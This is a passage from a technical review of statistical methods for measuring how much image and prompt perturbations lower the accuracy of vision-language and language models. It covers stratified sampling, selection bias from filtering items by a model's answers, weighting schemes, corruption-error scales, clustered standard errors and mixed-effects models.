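Proportional sampling suits a team that only needs the drop for the pool's own mix. The sample's unweighted average estimates the pooled drop of 9.2 points, but the sample has only 80 items for estimating the drop in the text stratum, where it is largest. Saxena and colleagues used this method for their 20% samples of MMBench and MMMU-Pro.

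Equal sampling suits comparisons between strata because it lowers the standard error of the gap from 6.2 to 4.2 points. Neyman allocation gives the most precise pooled drop for a mix known in advance. In both cases the unweighted average of the sample is wrong for the pool, so researchers have to reweight the strata before reporting a pooled figure.

The advantage of Neyman allocation is small here, and it depends on knowing the standard deviations. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that evaluators usually have to learn these from the same observations they use for the estimate, and it proposes an algorithm that updates the allocation as results arrive. A small pilot can give a badly wrong standard deviation. With 20 object items and a 6% chance that each one changes, there is a 29% chance that none will change. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no items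 to the largest stratum. Setting a minimum number of items per stratum prevents this.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compared proportional and Neyman allocation for measuring the accuracy of image classifiers. They grouped images into strata by how likely the model seemed to be right. Stratifying cut the number of labelled images needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on Stanford Cars, but did not reduce it on Dmlab Frames. The team found proportional allocation consistently reliable, and Neyman allocation sometimes improved on it. They aimed for one accurate average per dataset, so their results provide little evidence about comparing question types.

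*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2024), a multiple-choice benchmark, samples its five categories nearly equally, with 223 to 258 test questions in each. One of its tests varied the answer options and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer with all three sets of options. In one setup, Idefics2's score fell by 26.0 points on counting but only 1.7 on questions about culture. These drops are larger than drops in ordinary accuracy would be, because three right answers are harder to get than one.

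### Keeping items because of how a model answered them

A carefully stratified sample can still mislead if researchers filter it by the model's own answers. Suppose a model samples its answers randomly and has a 0.8 probability of getting each item right on any run. If the researchers run it once and keep only the items it got right, its accuracy on those items is 100% by construction. On a second run, its expected accuracy is 80%, a drop of 20 points without any perturbation. If the researchers had blurred the images for the second run, they would have wrongly attributed this drop to the blur.

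This is regression to the mean. Some of the first answers were right by luck, and the model will get some of those items wrong when it is tested again. The effect is smaller when fewer items are unstable. If a model always gets 70% of items right, always gets 10% wrong and has a 50% chance of getting each of the rest right, its accuracy is also 80%, but the spurious fall is only about 6 points.

The remedy is to select items using one run and measure the drop on others. In the first example, a fresh clean run and a run with a harmless perturbation would both score 80% on the selected items, so the drop would correctly be zero. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies this rule to coding agents, choosing test items using past runs and evaluating the choice only on later ones.

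A model that always gives the same reply to the same input will not lose lucky correct answers on a rerun, but keeping only the items it first got right still changes what the drop in accuracy measures. If clean accuracy is 80%, and the perturbation turns 12% of all items from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the ordinary drop is 8 points. Among the items that were right to begin with, the drop is 12/80, or 15 points, because the filter has removed every item that the perturbation could correct. The 15-point figure is a reasonable measure of the share of correct answers the model loses, but it is not comparable with an ordinary drop from another paper.

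Filtering each model by its own successes also leaves the models with different items. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests whether coding models break parts of a website that already worked, therefore compares models only on the tasks that all of them completed. Wan and Wang similarly used the 469 questions that all four of their models answered correctly on clean input. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to relatively easy questions, since the weakest model got only 41% of the full set right.

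A search for failures across many conditions can also pick up failures that are due to chance. Wan and Wang took the questions that a model passed on clean input and under 40 separate changes to the image or the question, then tried 400 combinations of those changes. Of the 540 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had passed, 28.7% failed under at least one combination. With 400 attempts per question, a random error in one run in 1,000 would be enough to make about a third of all questions fail at least once. They therefore re-ran every failure. About 90% recurred, and 151 of the 155 affected questions failed again under at least one combination, so chance explains little of the result.

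### DRBench and a model's own weak items

Some benchmarks deliberately select items by how models answer them. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced DRBench, which builds a separate test set for each model from the items that model handles badly. The researchers started with 13,251 items from six benchmarks and kept two kinds. On the first kind, the model gives the same wrong answer with the real image and with images that are black or full of noise. On the second, its answer changes when the researchers alter the general instructions that accompany the question.

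The team chose this design partly because a fixed public benchmark can leak into training data, and a model can do well on it while failing on other items. They also wanted to measure what a new method adds, separately from how good the underlying model is. Their data support the point that weak items differ between models. They selected 24.7% of the pool for LLaVA-NeXT and 13.3% for Qwen2-VL, but only 7.3% for both. Still, the overlap would have been about 3.3% if the models' weaknesses were unrelated, so they share more weak items than expected by chance.

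LLaVA-NeXT necessarily scores exactly 0% on its own items of the first kind, while Qwen2-VL scores 6.1%. Tang and colleagues selected the items using each model's most probable answer but tested Qwen2-VL with its default random sampling, so it got some items right by chance.

Tang and colleagues' method, self-critical inference (SCI), runs the model on several altered images and instructions and combines the results. The table shows how much the choice of items matters when they evaluate it. The figures are percentage accuracy with five rounds.

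| Test items | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-NeXT with SCI | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL with SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weak items | 18.8 | 34.2 | 14.5 | 29.5 |
| The other model's weak items | 32.9 | 36.6 | 60.3 | 62.8 |
| All 13,251 items | 70.5 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

Qwen2-VL leads by 10 points on the full set and has about half as many weak items, but the first row alone could make it look like the weaker model. SCI adds about 15 points in that row, 2.5 to 3.7 points on items selected with the other model, and 0.3 to 0.4 points on the full set.

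Tang and colleagues attribute the small gains on the full set to weak items making up only part of it, but that cannot be the whole explanation. For LLaVA-NeXT, SCI added about 505 correct answers on the 3,270 weak items, which would have raised accuracy on the full set by 3.8 points if nothing else had changed. The actual gain was about 44 answers, so the model must have lost about 460 on the remaining items. It already got most of those right, so a new method could introduce many more errors than it could correct. The paper reports the full-set results needed to see this loss.

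### BENCH-C and items that react to corruption

Sui and colleagues also favoured sensitive items when they built the BENCH-C test set, but they used separate models to find them. They argued that many benchmark questions get the same answer however badly the image is degraded, and so are of little use for telling models apart.

They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and ran three small models on them under every corruption. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answer varied over the five severities:

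variation = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of squared answer shares)

Here *K* is the number of options. If a model answers A three times and B twice on a four-option question, the variation is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. If it always answers A, the variation is zero, whether or not A is right. The team kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied. They then scored each question on its variation and on how much it differed from the questions already selected, and kept the 849 with above-average scores.

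None of the three models used to select questions is among the 13 tested, so a tested model's lucky or unlucky answers could not affect which questions entered the set. The choice of selecting models still mattered somewhat. When the team repeated the selection without one of them, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained.

Using separate models doesn't make the sample representative. Selection increased the share of questions about maps, charts and web pages and reduced the share about driving and general impressions of a scene. The average drop of 7.2 points therefore applies to questions that are sensitive to corruption. Sui and colleagues say that BENCH-C does not estimate how common failures are in natural use. Running the 13 models on a few hundred random questions from the original 4,000 would show how much the selection enlarges the drop.

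Models used only to select items may still share weaknesses with the tested models, particularly if they come from the same developer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, checked for this by comparing each model family's scores on the full set with its scores on items chosen without that family. Any gains by OpenAI's and Google's models on the items chosen without their own families could be due to chance, but the paper still advises caution about families that took part in the selection. Sterz and colleagues based one category of questions on mistakes GPT-4 and Gemini made when describing pictures, and they recommend using that category only to compare other models.

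The simplest safeguard is to report results on the full set beside those on the selected subset. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests models that check medical reasoning, does this for a hard subset of 700 of its 6,500 items. One condition for inclusion was that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original question in all eight attempts. If it had an even chance of answering a question correctly, the probability of eight straight failures would be 1 in 256. The subset was not much harder for nine other models. Eight of them scored lower on it than on the full set, but the average drop across all nine was only 1.5 points.

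### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers can also shape a sample by excluding sources before they run any model. This avoids regression to the mean, but it limits what the results cover. Wan and Wang left out datasets about text in street scenes and other images, as well as VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. They wanted edits to a question to test only how well the model understood it.

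A model might be shown a photograph of a café menu and asked, "How much is the latte?" If a typing error turns "latte" into "larte", the model may understand the request and still fail to find the matching word on the menu. A wrong answer could then come from either misunderstanding the question or failing to match the word. Wan and Wang could interpret the edits more easily on the datasets they kept. Two people checked 300 edited questions and judged that all of them kept their meaning.

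Because the sample excludes text-reading datasets, the results do not cover damage to text inside images, as Wan and Wang acknowledge. A company whose users photograph medicine labels would learn little from the study about the questions that matter most to it. The reason for the exclusion applies only to edits of the question, so a team with a larger budget could keep these datasets as a separate stratum and test them with image corruption alone.

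## Choosing weights and a scale for the effect

After measuring the drop for each stratum, researchers must decide how much each stratum counts towards the overall figure and what unit to express the drop in. Either choice can change which dataset or model looks most vulnerable, even though the models' replies stay the same.

### Three sets of weights

In the invented test set used earlier, blur lowers accuracy by 4 points on object presence and by 30 points on reading text. The overall drop depends on the weights as follows.

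| Weights | Object presence | Reading text | Overall drop | What the drop describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By item | 80% | 20% | 9.2 | this test set |
| Equal by stratum | 50% | 50% | 17.0 | a typical question type |
| By intended use | 10% | 90% | 27.4 | questions about medicine labels |

Weighting by item makes sense when the test set resembles the questions the claim is about. Otherwise, common question types dominate the result. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) gives an example from COCO-VQA, an early dataset of questions about photographs. Improving accuracy by 15% on questions that begin with "is" or "are" would raise the overall score by more than 5%, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1%.

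Equal weights prevent this, but the result then depends on how researchers define the strata. If they split the text-reading stratum into street signs and documents, and each loses 30 points, the equally weighted drop rises from 17.0 to 21.3 because text now makes up two of the three strata. This is another reason to fix the strata before seeing any results.

Choosing weights for an intended use requires estimating what users will ask, for example from a sample of their past questions. A rough estimate is often enough. If the share of text questions is between 70% and 95%, the drop is between 22.2 and 28.7 points, well above the 9.2 points that item weights give.

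### What reweighting costs

Researchers can apply new weights to a finished sample by using the target's shares in the pooled-drop formula. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

This is the same as giving each item a weight equal to its stratum's target share divided by that stratum's share of the sample. Suppose a sample has 900 object items and 100 text items, and the team wants the two types to count equally. Each object item gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each text item a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

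Half of the result now rests on 100 items, so it is less precise. A common approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. The 1,000 reweighted items give about the same precision as 360 equally weighted ones, 180 of each type. Adding object items hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective size only to 400. With the medicine-label weights, the effective size is 123.

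The approximation assumes that outcomes vary equally in both strata. With the standard deviations from the earlier allocation example, 0.24 for object items and 0.54 for text items, the sample would be worth only about 235 items drawn in equal numbers. The exact standard error is

√(sum over strata of (target share)² × variance per item / number of items)

A team that knows its target weights in advance can avoid most of this cost when it allocates the sample.

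### Mean-per-type accuracy

Kafle and Kanan proposed scores that give each question type equal weight for TDIUC, a benchmark of 1.65 million questions in 12 types. Object-presence questions make up 40% of the benchmark, and 22% are "absurd" questions about things that are not in the picture, to which the right answer is "does not apply". Questions about what an object is useful for make up 0.03%.

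- Arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on the question types.
- Harmonic mean-per-type accuracy is the number of types divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those accuracies. One very low accuracy pulls it down sharply.
- Normalised mean-per-type accuracy starts one level lower. Within each type, it averages the accuracies on each distinct correct answer, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. It then takes the arithmetic or harmonic mean over the types.

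Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Question type | Correct answer | Items | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | yes | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Object presence | no | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Counting | two | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Counting | seven | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The model gets 68 of 80 object questions right (85%) and 10 of 20 counting questions (50%), so its simple accuracy is 78%. The arithmetic mean of the two type accuracies is 67.5%, and their harmonic mean is 2/(1/85 + 1/50) = 63.0%. Normalising changes the accuracies to (95 + 55)/2 = 75% for object questions and (60 + 20)/2 = 40% for counting questions, which lowers the arithmetic mean to 57.5% and the harmonic mean to 52.2%.

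Kafle and Kanan trained and tested visual question answering models, the predecessors of today's vision-language models. The results for four of them show the effect of replacing simple accuracy with other averages. MLP is a plain neural network, MCB combines the image and question in a more elaborate way, MCB-A also learns which parts of the image to attend to, and RAU works through a question in several steps.

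| Model | Simple | Arithmetic | Harmonic | Arithmetic, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 42.80 | 31.36 |
| MCB | 79.20 | 65.75 | 58.03 | 39.81 |
| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 59.00 | 41.04 |
| MCB-A | 81.86 | 67.90 | 60.47 | 42.24 |

MLP beats MCB on simple accuracy but loses on every other measure. Its lead comes from the absurd questions, on which it scores 96.0% against MCB's 83.4%. Given their share of the dataset, that difference accounts for about 2.8 points of simple accuracy, more than MLP's overall lead of 1.9 points.

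RAU and MCB-A also swap ranks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The published scores for the object-use questions are all consistent with a test set of 171 items, which determ

ine a twelfth of the arithmetic mean. If RAU had answered two more of them correctly, it would have drawn level with MCB-A. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to these items. MLP trails MCB by 15 points on the harmonic mean, and about half of that gap comes from the 171 questions.

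Normalising scores so that every answer counts equally can lower them sharply. MCB-A's accuracy on naming the specific kind of object in a picture dropped from 85.5% to 23.2%. To test whether rare answers were simply harder, Kafle and Kanan trained MCB on only the questions with rare answers. It then did better on such questions, across all question types, than the version trained on everything, so a bias towards common answers must explain part of the low normalised scores.

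An advantage of the arithmetic mean for robustness evaluations is that its drop equals the average of the drops on each question type. The drop in the harmonic mean can exceed the drop on every type. If accuracy stayed at 90% on object questions and fell from 30% to 5% on text questions, the harmonic mean would fall from 45.0% to 9.5%, a drop of 35.5 points, although neither type lost more than 25.

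### The same loss on four scales

Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur reduced their nine models' accuracy more on MMBench than on MMMU-Pro. The table gives the loss in points and in three other units based on the models' average clean accuracy and visual gain.

| Measure of the loss | MMBench | MMMU-Pro | Worse on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy | 8.1 | 5.5 | MMBench |
| Share of clean accuracy | 9% | 15% | MMMU-Pro |
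| Share of visual gain | 17% | 46% | MMMU-Pro |
| Increase in wrong answers | 68% | 9% | MMBench |

All four rows are correct. A user who asks 100 MMBench-like questions will get about eight more wrong answers, compared with five or six more for MMMU-Pro. But the image adds only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, and the blur removes nearly half of that gain. The number of wrong answers rises by a much larger proportion on MMBench because the models made so few errors there before the blur.

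A claim that one kind of question is "more vulnerable" is incomplete without a scale. Percentage points are usually best for someone who wants to know how many extra errors to expect. The share of visual gain better shows how much useful visual information the model has lost. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever one supports their claim.

Saxena and colleagues call the share of visual gain relative corruption error:

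relative corruption error = drop / visual gain × 100%

A value of 100% means the corrupted image is no more useful than no image, and a higher value means it is worse than no image. The reported value for mild glass blur on MMMU-Pro is 44.6% instead of 46%, presumably because the division was done for each model before averaging.

The reversal seen with glass blur also appears in the averages over all 133 settings. Relative corruption error averages 5.5% on MMBench and 8.2% on MMMU-Pro, but the same results imply average drops of about 2.5 points on MMBench and 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro.

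Dividing by a small visual gain makes the measure unstable. Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and an average relative corruption error of −6.8%, so corruption slightly improved its accuracy. But 6.8% of 7.1 points is only half a point, or two or three questions out of 532. The same improvement on MMBench, where the model's visual gain is 48.2 points, would appear as −1%.

The visual gain is itself an estimate. If removing the image changed whether Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 30% of 532 items, the 95% margin of error on its 7.1-point gain would be about 4.6 points. A 2-point drop could then be from 17% to 80% of the true gain. If the gain were 47 points with the same margin, the same drop would be between 3.9% and 4.7% of the true gain.

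Saxena and colleagues describe two corruptions as "truly adversarial" for this model because their relative corruption error exceeds 100%. The model's largest drop under any corruption was 7.4 points, so the drop exceeded the visual gain by at most 0.3 points, or one or two questions. A safer description is that these corruptions removed roughly all of a small benefit. Publishing the drop and the visual gain beside the ratio helps readers recognize such cases.

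### Mean corruption error

Saxena and colleagues also rank their models by mean corruption error, the average of this ratio over all kinds of corruption:

corruption error = model's error rates added over severities / reference model's error rates added over severities

If a model gets 12%, 15% and 21% of items wrong at the three severities of fog, and the reference model gets 16%, 20% and 24% wrong, the corruption error for fog is 48/60, or 80%.

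The formula does not subtract errors on clean images. A model whose error rate doubles from 10% to 20% under fog therefore gets a better score than one whose error rate rises only from 20% to 22%. This ranking is reasonable for choosing the model that will make fewer mistakes in fog, but not for measuring how much fog raises each model's error rate.

The choice of reference model also matters, because a corruption gets less weight when the reference model does badly on it. In an invented example, model A gets 10% of blurred items and 40% of noisy items wrong, while model B gets 20% and 28% wrong.

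| Reference model's errors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% under blur, 80% under noise | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| 80% under blur, 50% under noise | 46.3% | 40.5% |

Model A is better than model B with the first reference model and worse with the second, although neither A nor B has changed. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, so adding a weaker model to the comparison could change the ranking of the others.

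### Easy and hard datasets

Robustness may also depend on how well a model can do a task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested this on language models with text-only tasks. They took 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Nine models answered every example under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise options (none, spaces replaced by another character, or a random string added) and two settings for the randomness of the output. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

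Across model–dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95–97%, the models gave fully consistent answers on 81–94% of examples. If errors fell at random across the versions of each example, accuracy that high would produce fully consistent answers on only 33–54% of examples.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results give a reason to keep measuring robustness separately, although they conclude that it comes mainly from competence at the task and may deserve less separate attention. The two gpt-oss models differed by only one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger one was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller one on 56%. When datasets differ as much as IMDB and GPQA, accuracy and robustness can correlate strongly overall even if models differ widely in robustness on the same dataset.

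They also examined published results on questions about tables, where the robustness score measured how little each example's score varied. On FinQA, the model with the lowest accuracy (4%) had the highest robustness score (63%), because the scores of a model that is almost always wrong can't vary much.

These results suggest that adding an easy dataset to a test set could make every model look more consistent. A difference in consistency between an easy dataset and a hard one may therefore reflect difficulty rather than question type. Comparing strata with similar clean accuracy, or plotting robustness against clean accuracy, helps separate the two effects.

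It's less clear that the finding extends to corrupted images. Under colour inversion, 13.8% of items on the easier MMBench changed between right and wrong, compared with 6.1% on MMMU-Pro. Rewording keeps all the information, so a competent model can recover the meaning, but image corruption can remove information that the answer depends on. Changes from one wrong answer to another also lower consistency, but these percentages don't include them.

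### Uneven benchmarks

*The Flaw of Averages* proposes a single number, HARMONY, for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. The method groups questions for which the model's predicted answers have similar probabilities. For group *i*, let *w*ᵢ be its share of the items and *a*ᵢ the model's accuracy on it, and let *μ* be overall accuracy. Each group then gets a value that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure:

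*m*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*b*)²)

Dividing each *m*ᵢ by the sum of all *m*ᵢ gives its share *p*ᵢ. HARMONY is the normalised entropy of these shares, which equals 1 when the shares are equal. GQA-OOD uses the same measure for the balance of answers. The width *b* is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02.

The table gives the result for four invented benchmarks with three groups each.

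| Shares of items | Accuracies | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 80%, 80%, 80% | 1.00 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.86 |
| equal | 90%, 60%, 50% | 0.72 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 90%, 60%, 50% | 0.56 |

HARMONY falls both when the groups differ in size and when the model does better on some than on others. In the second row, accuracy is 80% in every group, so the benchmark's composition cannot affect the score, but HARMONY is still below 1. The width *b* grows with the differences in accuracy, but HARMONY may not. Changing the accuracies in the third row to 80%, 65% and 60% halves every difference but leaves HARMONY at 0.72. A low value is therefore a reason to look at the groups, but it doesn't show how far a different mix could move the score.

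In the rebalancing experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, choosing items that were too similar to others. Scores stayed fairly stable on some benchmarks, including BoolQ, and shifted on others, including the medical benchmark PubMedQA. The researchers removed more items from less even benchmarks, so heavier pruning may explain part of the larger shifts. The paper does include an analysis of sensitivity to the pruning rate.

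All the main results come from language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The same formula could use each group's drop in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, but the experiments did not test this.

### Overlapping benchmarks

Equal weights cause a different problem when several benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, because each extra one adds to that skill's influence. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, give less weight to benchmarks in crowded groups. They turn each benchmark's description into a vector and convert the distance between two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is then

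weight = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

before rescaling. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1, and five identical copies have a weight of 1/5 each, so together they count as one. The three versions of POPE share all their yes-items. If their descriptions had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, each version would have a weight of 1/2.8 = 0.36, and the three would count as 1.07 benchmarks instead of three.

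Lin and Lin tested this on 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, using developers' published scores. They added four copies of one benchmark at a time and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights.

The benefit disappeared when few models had scores for the copies. When only 25% of the models with a score on the original also had one on the copies, models moved 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. If a model had a score only on the original, that skill got a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin corrected this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had reported, which reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

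The new weights protect against duplicates, but they did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation, and there is little evidence that they measure ability more accurately. Models also do not necessarily behave similarly on tasks with similar descriptions. On a separate collection of tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how much models' unexpected successes and failures on those tasks coincided.

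Lin and Lin describe the models they studied as language models, and they combined ordinary scores rather than drops in score under perturbation. Blur could affect scores differently on two visual benchmarks with similar descriptions if one has much smaller images. For vision-language models, the method is a reasonable way to find possible duplicates, but researchers should check the items before reducing a benchmark's weight.

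### One headline number or separate results

A single score is useful because people often have to choose one model. It is also more precise than the result for any one stratum, and reporting it makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the strata on which its model did well. Kafle and Kanan wanted a unified score for TDIUC even though they also published accuracy on all 12 question types.

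The main objection is that the number depends on choices about which reasonable people disagree. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to combine several rankings into one. The study used results for language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions, and counted one model as beating another if it did better on most measures of performance. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking of the three models agrees with all three results. The study found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

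Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but creates another problem. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two models already in the comparison. Some sets of rankings avoid these difficulties. For example, majority voting gives a consistent order if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure has a point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them.

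The same cycles could arise if researchers compared models in pairs and ranked the one that was more robust on more question types higher. A weighted average of drops in percentage points avoids both problems, because each model's average depends only on its own replies and the weights. Any disagreement is then about the weights, which researchers can state openly.

Publishing only the separate results also has drawbacks, because strata are often small and readers tend to notice the worst one. Suppose blur lowers accuracy by exactly 8 points in each of ten strata, and each measured drop has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the earlier 200-item example. The largest of the ten measured drops would average about 12.3 points, so a team that reported its "worst stratum" would usually overstate the drop.

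The case for always publishing the stratum results is stronger, because readers can calculate any weighted average from them but cannot recover them from the average. Readers need the number of items, clean accuracy, blind baseline and drop for each stratum. A single weighted average is worth adding when the intended use determines the weights, or when one model has the larger drop in every stratum, since any shared set of weights then ranks the models the same way. When the ranking depends on the weights, reporting where it changes is more informative. For example, Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B have equal drops under heavy upsampling when MMBench makes up 61% of the items.

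## Testing whether an effect holds beyond the datasets used

Suppose blur lowers accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across six sources. A team that calls this result reliable could mean that new questions from the same six sources would show the drop again, or that an untested seventh source would probably show a drop too.

The claim about a seventh source needs much more evidence. Testing more items from the six sources makes the estimate for those sources more precise, but it adds very little information about how much sources differ. The team has only six observations of that difference, even if each source supplies thousands of items.

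### Items that share an image

Even the claim about the tested sources needs a correct margin of error. The sample-size correction for questions that share an image relied on an assumed correlation between their outcomes, but once the results are in, researchers can use the observed correlation instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population and shows how to adjust the standard error when questions come in related groups. For example, if blur makes a street sign unreadable, all the questions about that sign may fail together, and four such failures are weaker evidence than four failures on separate photographs.

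A clustered standard error allows for this. Let *d* be an item's clean score minus its blurred score, *d̄* the average of *d*, which is the drop, and *n* the number of items. Then

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over images of (sum of (*d* − *d̄*) over the image's items)²)

Miller gives this formula for the difference between two models that answer the same questions. Here the clean and blurred runs take the place of the two models.

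Suppose a test has 400 questions, four on each of 100 images, and blurring the images turns 40 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by 10 percentage points, with an ordinary standard error of √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points. The standard error clustered by image depends on how the 40 lost answers are spread across the images.

| Lost answers | Clustered standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
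|---|---|---|
| one on each of 40 images | 1.2 | 7.6 to 12.4 |
| two on each of 20 images | 2.0 | 6.1 to 13.9 |
| all four on each of 10 images | 3.0 | 4.1 to 15.9 |

In the last row, the deviations sum to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for each of the 10 affected images and 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 for each of the other 90. The squares of these sums total 10 × 12.96 + 90 × 0.16 = 144. Taking the square root and dividing by the 400 questions gives a standard error of 12/400, or 3 points. This is twice the ordinary standard error, and the same as for a test with only 100 independent questions. In the first row, the standard error is slightly smaller than the ordinary one because the losses are spread more evenly across images than they would be by chance.

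Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three text benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which presents each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. These ratios apply to scores on a single run. The ratio for a drop in score under blur could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the changes cluster.

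### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles related items by splitting each score into parts. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses

score = overall mean + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + noise

The model effect is fixed, so the analysis estimates one number for each model. The cluster and question effects are random, so the analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. In a robustness test, the "clean" and "blurred" image conditions replace the models, and the difference between their effects is the drop in performance.

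For a single model's score, the mixed model and Miller's formula give the same standard error in expectation if any two questions in a cluster are equally correlated and the correlation is the same in every cluster. The results can differ if only some passages have near-duplicate questions. Miller's formula still works in that case because it uses the observed deviations directly, while the mixed model applies one average correlation to all clusters. A gap between the two standard errors is therefore a useful warning that the correlations may be unequal.

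Leaving out the question effect loses most of the precision gained by testing models on the same questions. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly in uncorrected tests and three after correction for multiple comparisons, but only two did in the mixed model, where the third missed the threshold by 0.0001.

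A drop in accuracy needs one more term. When we subtract the blurred score from the clean score on the same question, the cluster and question effects cancel. The model then treats the remaining changes as independent, and in the last row of the table above it would give a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of 3.0. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's paired, clustered formula as the two-model case of the mixed model, but the two agree only when the changes within a cluster are uncorrelated. One remedy is to model the changes themselves:

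change on an item = average drop + source's deviation + image's deviation + noise

The image term accounts for the tendency of questions about the same picture to fail together. If the source effects are fixed, the results apply only to the sources tested, whereas random source effects let the analysis estimate the average drop across a population of sources and how much the drop varies among them.

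Mixed models can fail without an obvious sign. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores. The software estimated both the cluster and question variances as zero, so the output showed no clustering. Comparing the result with Miller's formula would reveal this error. Right-or-wrong scores also do not follow a normal distribution, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a logistic mixed model or a rank-based test.

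### Testing for an interaction

If a perturbation does more damage in one stratum than in another, the perturbation and the stratum interact. A common mistake is to infer an interaction from separate significance tests. Suppose accuracy drops by 8 points on counting questions and 5 points on colour questions, each with a standard error of 3. Only the 8-point drop is significant at the 5% level, but the two drops differ by 3 points with a standard error of 4.2, so there is no good evidence that counting is more vulnerable. The sound approach is to test the difference itself or, with many strata, all the differences together.

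Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, ran a test of this kind on language models. They used three datasets whose questions have correct answers (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy) and three that ask for opinions or values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Models from four families answered every item under many versions of the prompt, with no randomness in the output. The prompts varied in seven ways: paraphrase, spelling mistakes, near-synonyms, logically equivalent instructions, new option labels, a new layout and a new option order.

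The outcome was whether the answer to each version matched the model's most common answer to that item. The team analysed it with generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlation between answers to the same item. The interaction terms measure whether the effect of each category of change differs between datasets. With six datasets and seven categories, there are (6 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 30 of these terms. The chi-squared statistic was 587.9, far too large to attribute to chance, since it would average about 30 if all the terms were zero.

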